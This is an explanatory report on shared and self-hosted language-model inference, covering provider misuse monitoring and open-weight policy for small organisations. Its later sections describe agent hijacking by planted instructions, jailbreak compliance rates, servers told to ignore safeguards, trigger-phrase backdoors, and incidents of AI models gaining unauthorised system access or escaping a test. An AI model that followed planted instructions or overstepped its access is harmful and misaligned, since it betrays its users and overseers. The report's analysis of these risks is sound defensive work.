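Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022), in *PETALS*, describe the best-known system for splitting. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer works on the numbers that the one before it produced. In Petals, each volunteer's machine holds several consecutive layers. The user's computer then generates text as follows:

1. It finds a chain of machines that together hold every layer, and measures the delay to nearby ones to choose the quickest route.
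2. It turns the prompt into numbers, using a small part of the model that it keeps itself.
3. The first machine runs these numbers through its layers, and the results pass along the chain.
4. The user's computer gets the final results back, works out the probabilities and picks a token.
5. The new token goes round the same chain, where each machine has kept its own part of the key-value cache.

Volunteers can switch off their machines at any time. The user's computer therefore keeps a copy of what it sent to each machine, and if a machine disappears, the user's computer sends the copy to another one with the same layers. The machines list the layers they hold in a shared directory. A new machine takes on the layers where the network is slowest, and if every machine with certain layers leaves, the remaining machines redistribute the layers to cover the missing ones.

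Borzunov and colleagues tested Petals on BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Storing the model's weights at 16 bits would have required 44 GPUs with 8 GB of memory each, and storing them at 8 bits halved the number of GPUs. Running on 14 machines across Europe and North America, Petals produced 0.83 tokens a second, so a 400-token letter would have taken eight minutes. That was over four times as fast as running BLOOM on one GPU and loading the weights from ordinary memory, which took at least 5.5 seconds a token.

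### Network delay and drafting

Suppose four members each hold a quarter of a model, one of them is the user, and a message takes 50 milliseconds to get from one machine to the next. Each token must pass around all four machines, which takes 200 milliseconds, so the user gets at most 5 tokens a second even if the machines calculate instantly. If the calculation takes 100 milliseconds in total, the speed falls to 3.3 tokens a second.

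A faster connection doesn't necessarily shorten the delay. When Borzunov and colleagues cut the bandwidth between twelve simulated machines by nine tenths, the speed for one user didn't change. When they also added 100 milliseconds of delay, the speed fell by more than half. Delay depends on the route traffic takes as well as the distance. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) reports tests on GPUs rented in Texas from two companies. One company sent all traffic through Virginia, and the model produced 1.2 tokens a second on its GPUs, compared with 11 to 17 on the other company's.

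A small model on the user's computer can speed up generation by guessing the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single trip round the chain. The large model accepts the guesses up to the first mistake and adds one token of its own. If each trip yields three tokens instead of one, the limit of 5 tokens a second rises to 15.

| Machines in the chain | Delay per hop | Limit at one token per trip | Limit at three tokens per trip |
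|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 ms | 25 tokens a second | 75 |
| 4 | 50 ms | 5 | 15 |
| 14 | 50 ms | 1.4 | 4.3 |

How much drafting helps in practice is less clear. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, got about four tokens per trip and made 8-billion-parameter models up to 2.59 times as fast. But their machines had very fast data-centre links, and an existing drafting method was already 2.3 times as fast as no drafting. Over a real link with an 80-millisecond round trip, Cunningham got only 1.2 to 1.3 tokens per trip and 8 to 9 tokens a second, hardly better than without drafting. This may be partly because Cunningham took the guesses from the large model's own earlier attempts instead of from a separate small model.

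Drafting can slow a chain down when many people use it, because every guess adds data that must cross each link. When Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, ran 32 requests at once over simulated home-speed connections of 250 megabits a second, drafting lowered total output from 95 tokens a second to 75. Lyu, Irukulapati and Champati (2026), in *Speculation at a Distance*, show that if one server can hold both the small model and the large one, keeping them together is faster than drafting on the user's own device.

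### What has replaced Petals

Newer systems mostly try to reduce the number of hops or the time machines spend waiting. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps each chain short and within one region. Machines report their speed and delays every second or two, and each new request gets the quickest chain available. On seven gaming GPUs about 10 milliseconds apart, Parallax ran the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and handled up to 3.6 times as many requests as an older system, but that was still only 0.4 requests a second. The paper calls the machines volunteer nodes, but they were in data centres, so home computers would probably do worse.

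BloomBee, which Chen and colleagues built on top of Petals, compresses the data that machines send each other. It also splits requests into smaller groups so that a machine can process one group while sending the results of another. With one GPU each in California, New Jersey and Canada, it ran a 30-billion-parameter model at 108 tokens a second, compared with 89 for Petals. The 108 tokens were spread across 32 requests, so each request got about 3.4 tokens a second. Chen and colleagues intend BloomBee for work that doesn't need an immediate response, such as processing large sets of documents.

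Splitting a model across computers is also poor value unless the computers are free. Chen and colleagues price a GPU at $0.56 an hour, so running the 30-billion-parameter model on the three GPUs would cost $4.32 per million tokens. Hosted services charge about the same for output from GLM-5.2, which is 25 times as large. If members lent idle cards and paid only for electricity, which costs $15 per card for a month of office hours, a million tokens would cost about $0.66. However, the smaller model takes up only 15 GB when quantised to 4 bits per weight, so any of the three GPUs could have run it alone.

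### co/core and the exchange of tokens

co/core, which Graze launched in June 2026 in response to the Fable 5 suspension, avoids splitting altogether. Members share their Macs, and each Mac runs a whole open-weight model. People sign in with an account from the social network Bluesky, and software written for OpenAI's API works without changes.

Graze members pay each other in tokens instead of money. Suppose a charity joins, receives the one million tokens given to every new user, and asks the network to summarise a published report. If the job uses 4,000 tokens, the charity's balance falls to 996,000, and both sides sign a record of the job. The owner of the Mac that did the work gets 95 per cent, or 3,800 tokens. The other 200 go into a fund that pays a dividend to active members at the end of the month.

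Graze's announcement says that the dividend fund goes to all active users, while the maker's comments on Product Hunt's *co/core* page say that it is shared in proportion to use. Suppose 40 active members used 10 million tokens between them that month, which would put 500,000 in the fund. The charity would receive 12,500 tokens from an equal split, about three times what it used, but only 200 from a proportional one. Equal shares would encourage people to open extra accounts, as would a million free tokens for each new account.

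A ten-person office that uses 10 million tokens a month would use up its starting balance in about two working days. To earn 10 million more, it would have to process about 10.5 million for other members, which would take 58 hours on a Mac that handles 50 tokens a second. An office without a suitable computer can't earn anything that way, although such offices need the network most. Silicon Florist mentions weekly token refreshes, which might help.

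The sums involved are tiny. *Darkbloom*, a set of personal notes on a commercial network of the same kind, lists a 26-billion-parameter model at $0.03 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. At those prices, the office's usage for a month would cost about 50 cents if 90% of the tokens were input. People who join co/core will need a reason other than money, such as wanting a network that no company can shut down.

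Graze has not published how many people use co/core. The Product Hunt page had 32 followers on launch day. By July, 44 people had starred the code on Graze's GitHub page and 16 had made their own copies. These figures show some interest from programmers, but not whether anyone relies on the service. Graze's own measures of success are modest: whether new users arrive by themselves, whether people use the service on many days in a row, and whether members keep their machines connected.

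### Who can read the prompts

A machine that runs a whole model for other members must receive the text of each request it answers. If members split a model across their computers instead, the other machines receive only streams of numbers, but software can often reconstruct the prompt from them.

In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) split the 65-billion-parameter Llama model among four participants and acted as the last one. Because the weights are public, a dishonest participant can search for the text that would have produced the numbers it received. The researchers recovered 88.4 per cent of the tokens in a set of airline reviews. Adding random noise to the numbers reduced this only to 79.5 per cent.

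Users can keep more of the layers on their own machine. In Cunningham's tests, an attacker recovered about 59 per cent of tokens when the user kept two layers and 35 per cent when the user kept eight. But Cunningham assumes the attacker doesn't have the weights of those layers, which anyone can get if the model is a downloaded one. Qu and colleagues recovered about 85 per cent even from a model whose user had added private training. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh, 2026) presents a newer defence that makes attacks up to 35 per cent less successful than existing defences do. If it took 35 per cent off Qu and colleagues' result, an attacker would still recover more than half the prompt.

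Hardware attestation is the main proposal for networks that share whole models. A chip in the machine signs a statement about the software the machine is running, and a remote user can check it before sending anything. In the strongest version, described in Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), the whole model runs inside a sealed area of the hardware, and only that area can decrypt the prompt.

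Macs don't offer this level of protection. co/core follows the approach of Darkbloom, whose software blocks the usual tools for inspecting a running program and requires Apple's system protections to stay on. In July 2026, Darkbloom promised that Mac owners "cannot read your prompts". By November, it acknowledged in its documentation that these measures do not make an owner "cryptographically unable to read the process".

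Part of the difficulty is proving that the right chip signed the statement. In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *way to attest that a Secure Enclave key is hardware-bound on macOS*, an Apple engineer wrote that an ordinary Mac app had no good way to prove this to a remote server. Darkbloom now checks new machines with App Attest, an Apple service that helps show whether a device and app are genuine. But Apple warns that App Attest can't definitively identify a device with a compromised operating system. Attestation on a Mac will therefore stop a curious owner, though a skilled one may be able to get around it.

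The founders of co/core tell people not to use it for confidential work and refer to "profound (likely hardware) security problems" that their experiment can't solve. A smaller privacy problem is that outsiders may be able to see who ran jobs for whom, because members keep the signed records where other exchanges can read them. The records don't include the text of each job.

### Whether the right model answered

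A signed record shows that two members agree a job took place, but it doesn't prove which model did it. If one credit buys one token from any model, as Silicon Florist describes, a Mac owner earns credits faster with a small model than with a large one. An owner could therefore advertise the large model but run the small one.

Members can check a computer's work by repeating the job on a trusted machine, but the results can differ even when both machines run the model correctly. Machines add numbers in different orders, which causes tiny rounding differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers. The paper's own method gives both machines the same random seed, the number that determines how a model picks between likely tokens. Over 98 per cent of tokens then match, and 300 tokens of output are enough to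 detect a 4-bit copy of a model.

The checker needs a trusted copy of the same model, which is possible if one member's machine can hold it. Checking takes less computation than generating because the trusted machine can process the finished text in a single pass. If a group checked a random 2 per cent of jobs, it would have an 87 per cent chance of catching a host that cheated on all 100 of its jobs, and an 18 per cent chance if the host cheated on only 10 of them.

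Members without a trusted copy of the model can send test questions to the host and compare its answers with those from a source they trust. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) does this with at most a few hundred tokens of output, but warns that a host could evade such audits by recognising published test questions and passing only those to the real model.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) notes that stronger checks need the host's cooperation. It also reports that a simple text classifier reliably recognised a 4-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama but did little better than guessing with the 8-billion-parameter version. This matters because most members' computers can run only small models.

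A host can also prove mathematically that it ran the right model, but producing the proof is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so proving a 100-token reply would take about three days.

### Machines that disappear

A model split across several machines works only while each of its layers is on a machine that is online. If each machine is online 95 per cent of the time, a model split across four machines is available 81 per cent of the time, and one split across 14 only 49 per cent. Keeping every part on two machines would raise the figure for 14 parts to 97 per cent, but would take twice as many computers. These figures assume that machines go offline independently, which is not true of charities that all switch off their computers at six o'clock.

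Parallax can work out a new arrangement for 256 GPUs in under 10 milliseconds, but the machines that take over missing layers still have to load the weights. Losing a machine disrupts a network much less when each machine runs a whole model, because any remaining machine with the same model can take the next request.

The network itself can also shut down. Silicon Florist recalls CPUsage, a start-up from co/core's home city that tried to sell people's spare computing power and ran out of money in 2014. co/core has only one exchange, which matches requests to machines and keeps the balances. Because members hold the job records in their own accounts, someone else could set up another exchange and continue from those records, but nobody has yet had to try this.

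### Which tasks each design suits

Splitting a model across members' computers suits large jobs that can run overnight and contain nothing confidential. At BloomBee's 108 tokens a second, three machines could write at most about 9,300 summaries of 500 tokens in twelve hours, not counting the time needed to read the documents. Splitting makes sense mainly when members need a model that none of them can run alone.

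Sharing whole models is fast enough for everyday use, such as translating a public leaflet or asking questions about a published report. But a member with a good enough Mac can run the same model on it and keep the text private, so the network mostly helps members who have no such machine or whose machine is busy. A clinic should not send patient records through either design. In the United States, it would generally need an agreement with every member whose machine might process the records, instead of with one operator.

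Neither design is a practical way to run the strongest open models. The largest model on Darkbloom's price list has 239 billion parameters, which would take about 120 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Few members will own a computer with the 465 GB that GLM-5.2 needs, let alone the 1.4 TB for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A group could in principle split Kimi K3.1 Pro between 14 Macs with 100 GB free on each. At 50 milliseconds per hop, one user would get at most 1.4 tokens a second, and a task that needs 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take over 19 hours. Drafting might cut that to six or seven hours if each pass through the Macs yielded three tokens. No one has published a test of the newer systems anywhere near this size, and the largest model in any of these experiments is BLOOM, from 2022.

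## What happens to safety monitoring when no provider is watching

When a dozen charities run a model on their own server, or on one another's Macs, no outside company checks what people do with it. This is the main attraction for anyone worried about privacy. But large providers also use their access to customers' requests to catch criminals, and a group that leaves them has to decide how much of that work it needs to do itself.

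### What a provider can see and do

A provider can check requests before the model answers and block any that look dangerous. It can compare one customer's requests over several weeks, or look for the same pattern across many accounts. It can close accounts, warn other companies and the police, and change the safeguards for every customer at once, as Anthropic did when it added a new classifier to Fable 5.

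Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators pick up suspicious activity from detection tools, partners and public sources. They then find out what the person was doing and, if possible, who it was, and ban the accounts. Some leads come from other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian scam network that OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp.

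*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the account holders had used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 had used it to move around inside a network they had broken into. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second.

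That rise may not mean that attackers became more dangerous, because the study includes only people Anthropic caught. Suppose each half of the year had 100 low-risk and 100 higher-risk attackers, and Anthropic caught all the low-risk ones. If it caught 50 of the higher-risk attackers in the first half and all 100 in the second, their share of those caught would rise from 33 to 50 per cent with no change in the attackers. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the 832 are not a random sample of banned accounts.

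Monitoring can also take time to work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, probably linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole a company's keys to AI services from its software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic stopped the activity, but only after the victims had been harmed.

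A ban or refusal may send the user elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's reports described a wider operation with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

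OpenAI learned all this only because the user came back to have the report edited. It found posts matching the campaign, but they had attracted little attention. The most-viewed meme on one art site had 108 views. The company could not check many of the user's other claims.

Providers' threat reports show that they catch some serious misuse. OpenAI (2025) says it disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. The reports can't show how many others OpenAI missed, how many banned users switched to another model, or how much harm the bans prevented.

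### What monitoring costs in privacy

This kind of monitoring requires providers to keep customers' text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each request and then discarding it isn't enough. This is why Fable 5 came with a 30-day retention rule.

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule also applies to Fable 5.1 and 5.2, including when customers buy them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Automated systems review the stored text, and Anthropic can keep it longer for a safety investigation or a legal requirement. A ten-person office that sends 150 requests each working day would have about 3,300 prompts and their replies stored at any time. If the office is a clinic, many of these might be about patients. The office could avoid this rule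 by using an older Claude model.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both developing systems that monitor text without their staff reading it. In Anthropic's version, customers can store the text in their own cloud account. Automated systems search it for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords, and the customer's staff review anything suspicious. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

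These systems will probably help banks more than charities. Anthropic designed its version with over 100 customers, including the largest US banks. OpenAI requires customers to set up their own storage and meet further technical conditions. A care provider with no technical staff would struggle to do that and would have nobody to review the alerts. Anthropic is temporarily letting some eligible customers use its Fable models without data retention, but it can withdraw that option.

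Provider monitoring can also hinder legitimate work. Soni and Singh report in *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* that some closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its break-in and could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

### Three risks that self-hosting affects differently

People who worry about losing provider monitoring often have three different risks in mind.

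| Risk | Who or what causes the harm | What changes when a clinic self-hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders download the weights and misuse them | Criminals or governments with their own copies | Almost nothing |
| People misuse the clinic's own server | Staff, volunteers, or someone with a stolen password | The clinic has to notice and stop it |
| The model harms the clinic | A faulty or tampered model, or an attacker who tricks it | The clinic has to choose, check and update the model |

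A criminal can download GLM-5.2 from the same site as the clinic. If the clinic deletes its copy and goes back to a large provider, the criminal can still use the model with nobody watching. Strong demand from small organisations might encourage developers to publish more weights, but one clinic's effect on that is negligible.

The clinic's choice also doesn't affect the safeguards in the criminal's copy of the model, and the criminal can remove them. Protection against outsiders therefore depends mostly on what the developer does before publishing the weights.

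### Experiments with safeguards that last

Training a model to refuse a question usually leaves the answer in its weights, so trained refusals are a weak safeguard once those weights are downloaded. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning dangerous biology in the first place.

Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model learned from the full data, and for the others, software flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the total in the main stage of training. A milder version used a classifier in the final stage to restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

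The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on questions about weapons-related biology. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens.

This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that a well-funded attacker would fail. Each retraining run took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost about $136 at the market rent Peng and colleagues used for Pegatron's GPUs, and a serious attacker could spend far more.

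Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the same kind of question. Another safeguard added after training reduced this problem, but none of the defences they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. They point out that someone who can find such a passage could also read it without a model, so the model may add little.

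The filter probably has to be strict. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets. The model still performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

In worst-case tests, OpenAI measured how dangerous gpt-oss would be without its safeguards. The company assumed an attacker who had skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of GPU time but couldn't build such a model from scratch. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while a retrained version beat human experts. Refusals are therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an open-weight model could become.

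The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored lower than the closed o3 model on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, but the two models had similar average scores in tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks.

The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in biology, though often by a small margin. This comparison probably exaggerates how much the release added, because OpenAI didn't retrain the other models in the same way.

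*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further than filtering, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

They measured how much medical text each model needed in later training to catch up with an unfiltered model:

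| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering plus suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging, although Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler setting for the largest model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2,700 times as many parameters as that model, so it is hard to know whether the trend would continue that far. An attacker could also easily collect 2.09 million tokens of text, which is only about 1.6 million words, or roughly twenty books.

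The two experiments also had very different results for filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models withstood training on 300 million tokens, while in *DETER* they caught up after about 0.1 million. The models, subjects and tests all differed. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about biology, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text. A developer who promises a "tamper-resistant" model should therefore say which test it passed.

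Researchers have begun to test filtering on other kinds of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at predicting viral proteins but no worse at predicting other proteins. The paper still calls robust safeguards for open-weight models an unsolved problem.

### Misuse of the organisation's own server

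When an organisation hosts its own model, nobody else will notice if its users do something harmful. A volunteer could use a charity's server to write scam messages, or an employee could use it to harass a former partner. A large provider might miss these cases too, but it has people and software looking for them.

The model itself may also refuse fewer requests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused when simply asked to write code that exploits a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed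 a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no active defenders. The smaller models that most small organisations run are much less capable of this sort of harm.

A careless organisation can also let outsiders use its server. Ollama, a popular free program for running models, accepts requests only from the same computer by default, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, scanned the internet for such servers over 293 days and found 175,108 in 130 countries.

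Most of these servers were open only briefly. The scans found 36 per cent of them only once, and about 23,000 persistent servers produced most of the activity. The total may count some machines more than once, because home internet connections often change address. Many of the servers belong to hobbyists, and the survey doesn't show how many belong to charities or clinics.

An open server is more dangerous if the model can use tools, for example to search files or call other software. About 48 per cent of the servers advertised this ability. A stranger who found a charity's assistant could ask it to summarise internal documents or list its passwords, and might get an answer without breaking into anything. Spammers could also use the charity's GPU for free. At least 201 servers ran with standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards.

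SentinelLABS counted servers that criminals could use, not servers that they had used, and its parent company sells security products. Still, an open server is the main way a small group's self-hosting could help outside criminals. A provider may notice unusual traffic from a stolen key, but the owner of an open server may notice only that the machine is slow. Outsiders who notice the problem often can't warn the owner either. The survey, for example, could not classify the networks of nearly a fifth of the servers.

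### Faulty, hijacked and tampered models

A model can harm an organisation even when all its users behave well. One way is agent hijacking, which CAISI describes as placing malicious instructions in material that an agent reads while working. For example, a clinic's assistant might open an email with hidden instructions to forward the patient list.

In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading US models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When testers used a common trick to get round refusals, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models.

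GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026, when none of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI used software to develop new attacks against each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed US ones. The 2025 results are therefore a poor guide to Chinese open-weight models as a group. F5 Labs, a security company's research team, also found large differences among these models in July 2026.

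CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and its announcement about DeepSeek quoted the commerce secretary as saying that American AI "dominates". That is a reason to be careful with its comparisons, but its favourable results for GLM-5.2 suggest that it doesn't simply mark Chinese models down. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use, so its results apply well to self-hosters.

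A model can also be unreliable on particular subjects. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. This would matter more to a newsroom or a human rights group than to a clinic writing appointment letters.

Tampering is harder to detect. Anyone can publish an altered copy of a popular model, and some older file formats, such as Pickle, can contain hidden programs that run when a user opens the file. F5 Labs recommends checking where a model came from, scanning the files, testing the model on an isolated machine and preferring formats such as Safetensors, which hold only data.

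A safer format stops hidden programs but not altered weights. Somebody could train a model to behave normally until it sees a certain phrase, and the file would look like any other. An organisation can check that nobody changed the file after publication by comparing its checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the publisher lists. A matching checksum wouldn't show that the publisher was honest, so a small organisation is safer with a copy from the original developer than with one from a stranger.

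Closed models can misbehave too. Anthropic reported on July 30, 2026, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. But a provider's customers get the fix automatically, whereas a self-hoster has to learn of the problem and install the fix.

### What a small operator can put in place

Cooley lists access control and usage monitoring among the duties that pass to an organisation when it hosts its own model. A charity can't copy a provider's team of investigators, but its problem is much smaller because it usually knows everyone who uses its server.

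Access control is the best place to start. The server should accept requests only from the office network or a secure connection to it, and each person should have their own account, which the charity closes when they leave. These steps would prevent the exposure found in the SentinelOne and Censys survey and take perhaps an afternoon. Limiting what agents can do also helps. An assistant that can draft emails but needs a person's approval to send them is much less dangerous if someone hijacks it.

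The charity could log who used the server, when, and how many tokens they used, without recording what they wrote. If a volunteer who normally sends 15 requests a day sent 3,000 overnight, the log would show it. That could reveal a stolen password without anyone reading confidential text. The log wouldn't reveal an employee who wrote one threatening letter. The charity could also keep the text of suspicious requests for 30 days and delete the rest immediately, as long as its users know this.

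An organisation could use a guard model to find suspicious requests. This is a small model that reads each prompt and reply and flags those that seem harmful. Open-weight guard models can run on the organisation's own machines, so the text stays private. At 8 bits per parameter, a guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 4 GB of memory for its weights.

False alarms are likely to be the main difficulty because harmful requests are rare. The twelve offices sharing a server send about 39,600 requests a month. Suppose, for illustration, that four of these are harmful and the guard model catches 90 per cent of harmful requests.

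| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False alarms a month | Staff time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 396 | 13 hours |
| 0.1% | 40 | 1 hour 20 minutes |

At a 1 per cent error rate, fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. Checking all the alerts would cost about $530 a month in staff time, nearly twice the $274 that the twelve offices spend on their shared card. Blocking flagged requests automatically would save this time but stop hundreds of legitimate requests.

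A guard model's published error rate may not apply to a particular charity. An organisation that helps victims of domestic abuse, for example, will handle many messages that describe violence. To check, it could run the guard model on 1,000 of its past messages that it knows are harmless. Even if the model flagged none of them, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or about 119 false alarms a month for the twelve offices.

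The organisation should make someone responsible for software updates on a regular schedule. It should promptly install security fixes for the program that runs the model, but keep the model itself at a fixed version until someone has tested the new one. It should also name one person, and a deputy, who can switch the server off, close an account and decide whom to tell if something goes wrong. Otherwise, each member of staff may assume that somebody else is checking the alerts.

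### Whether a shared server can monitor better

A shared server can make much of this cheaper. One administrator can set up accounts, updates and a guard model for twelve organisations, and can notice when the same attacker tries passwords at several of them. The administrator is also more independent. If a charity runs its own server and the director misuses it, staff may be afraid to act, but an outside administrator has less to lose.

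But twelve offices are still far too few to learn about serious misuse from experience. If one user in 10,000 does something seriously harmful each year, a provider with ten million users would have 1,000 cases a year to study, while a group of 120 people would have one about every 83 years. The group would therefore depend on warnings from elsewhere, just as OpenAI relied on WhatsApp's tip, and its administrator would need to follow security notices for its model and software.

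Sharing also gives one administrator access to confidential text from all the members. The group could reduce this risk by copying the division of work in Anthropic's new system. The operator would run the guard model and keep only usage counts, and each member would store its own text and check its own alerts. This would protect privacy better but make the checks less independent, because a director who misused the server might be the person who received the alert. The group could also send the most serious kinds of alert, without the text, to a second member.

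Safety monitoring would be harder on a network of members' own computers. Even where each machine runs a whole model, its owner handles only a few of any one user's requests. A central exchange such as co/core's could count requests and close accounts, but to detect much else it would have to receive the text or rely on the machines' owners to check it.

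## What rules on releasing open weights would mean for small organisations

The rules that governments are considering for open-weight models apply to companies that train models, host them or sell software to the state, and few mention the people who use them. A charity is affected later, when a developer stops publishing weights or a host drops a model. As of December 2026, a private organisation in the United States can still download and run almost any open-weight model, including Chinese ones. The EU's rules mostly impose duties on developers.

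### How US policy changed

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications, reported that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting models with widely available weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. The first US export rule on model weights, issued in January 2025, covered certain closed models but excluded any whose weights were public, as the essay *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. Its AI Action Plan, published in July, encouraged open models and left the decision to release them to developers.

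US officials became more concerned in 2026, when the best open-weight models were Chinese and many American companies had started using them. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises a July Axios report on the measures they had discussed. These included official warnings about Chinese models, limits on government purchases, and an order making US hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models and accept liability if someone compromised them. Earlier attempts had failed because other officials worried about innovation, but several of them had since left. One source said the new approach was meant to be "slower and more durable" than a ban.

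Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and others replied with an open letter on July 24, asking the government to build a strong American open ecosystem and avoid restrictions that "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas" (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, counts more than 230 signatories besides Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta.

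The campaign seems to have worked, at least for American models. On August 4 the White House showed AI companies its voluntary framework for testing new models before release. Three people familiar with the policy said it left out open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering models made by US companies. Chinese models also appear to be outside the framework, which covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026).

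Xinhua adds that open-weight models could face review later if their capabilities jump. The White House has no plans to publish the framework, so developers and users who rely on the exemption can't check when it would end.

The exemption also gives developers an odd incentive to publish their models' weights. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered an outside company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, which would exempt that model from review under the current framework. MacCarthy is right that this makes no sense as a safety policy, because publishing a model's weights doesn't make it safer.

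### The position in December 2026

US officials had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies over their models by mid-November, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Several proposals would make Chinese models harder to use but would not ban them.

| Measure | Latest known status | Whom it would bind |
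|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Voluntary framework, August 2026 | Developers of the strongest closed US models |
| Public disclosure of Chinese model use | Under discussion in November | US companies such as Airbnb |
| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced on October 1 | Federal agencies, and firms that sell them software |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill | Approved in committee by mid-October | The Defense Department and its suppliers |
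| Recommendations by two House committees | Published on November 20 | Nobody yet |

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter article, gives the fullest account of the bills. The FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models, and from buying software that relies on them. A five-person firm that built a form-filling tool on Qwen could still sell it to charities, but not to the Department of Veterans Affairs.

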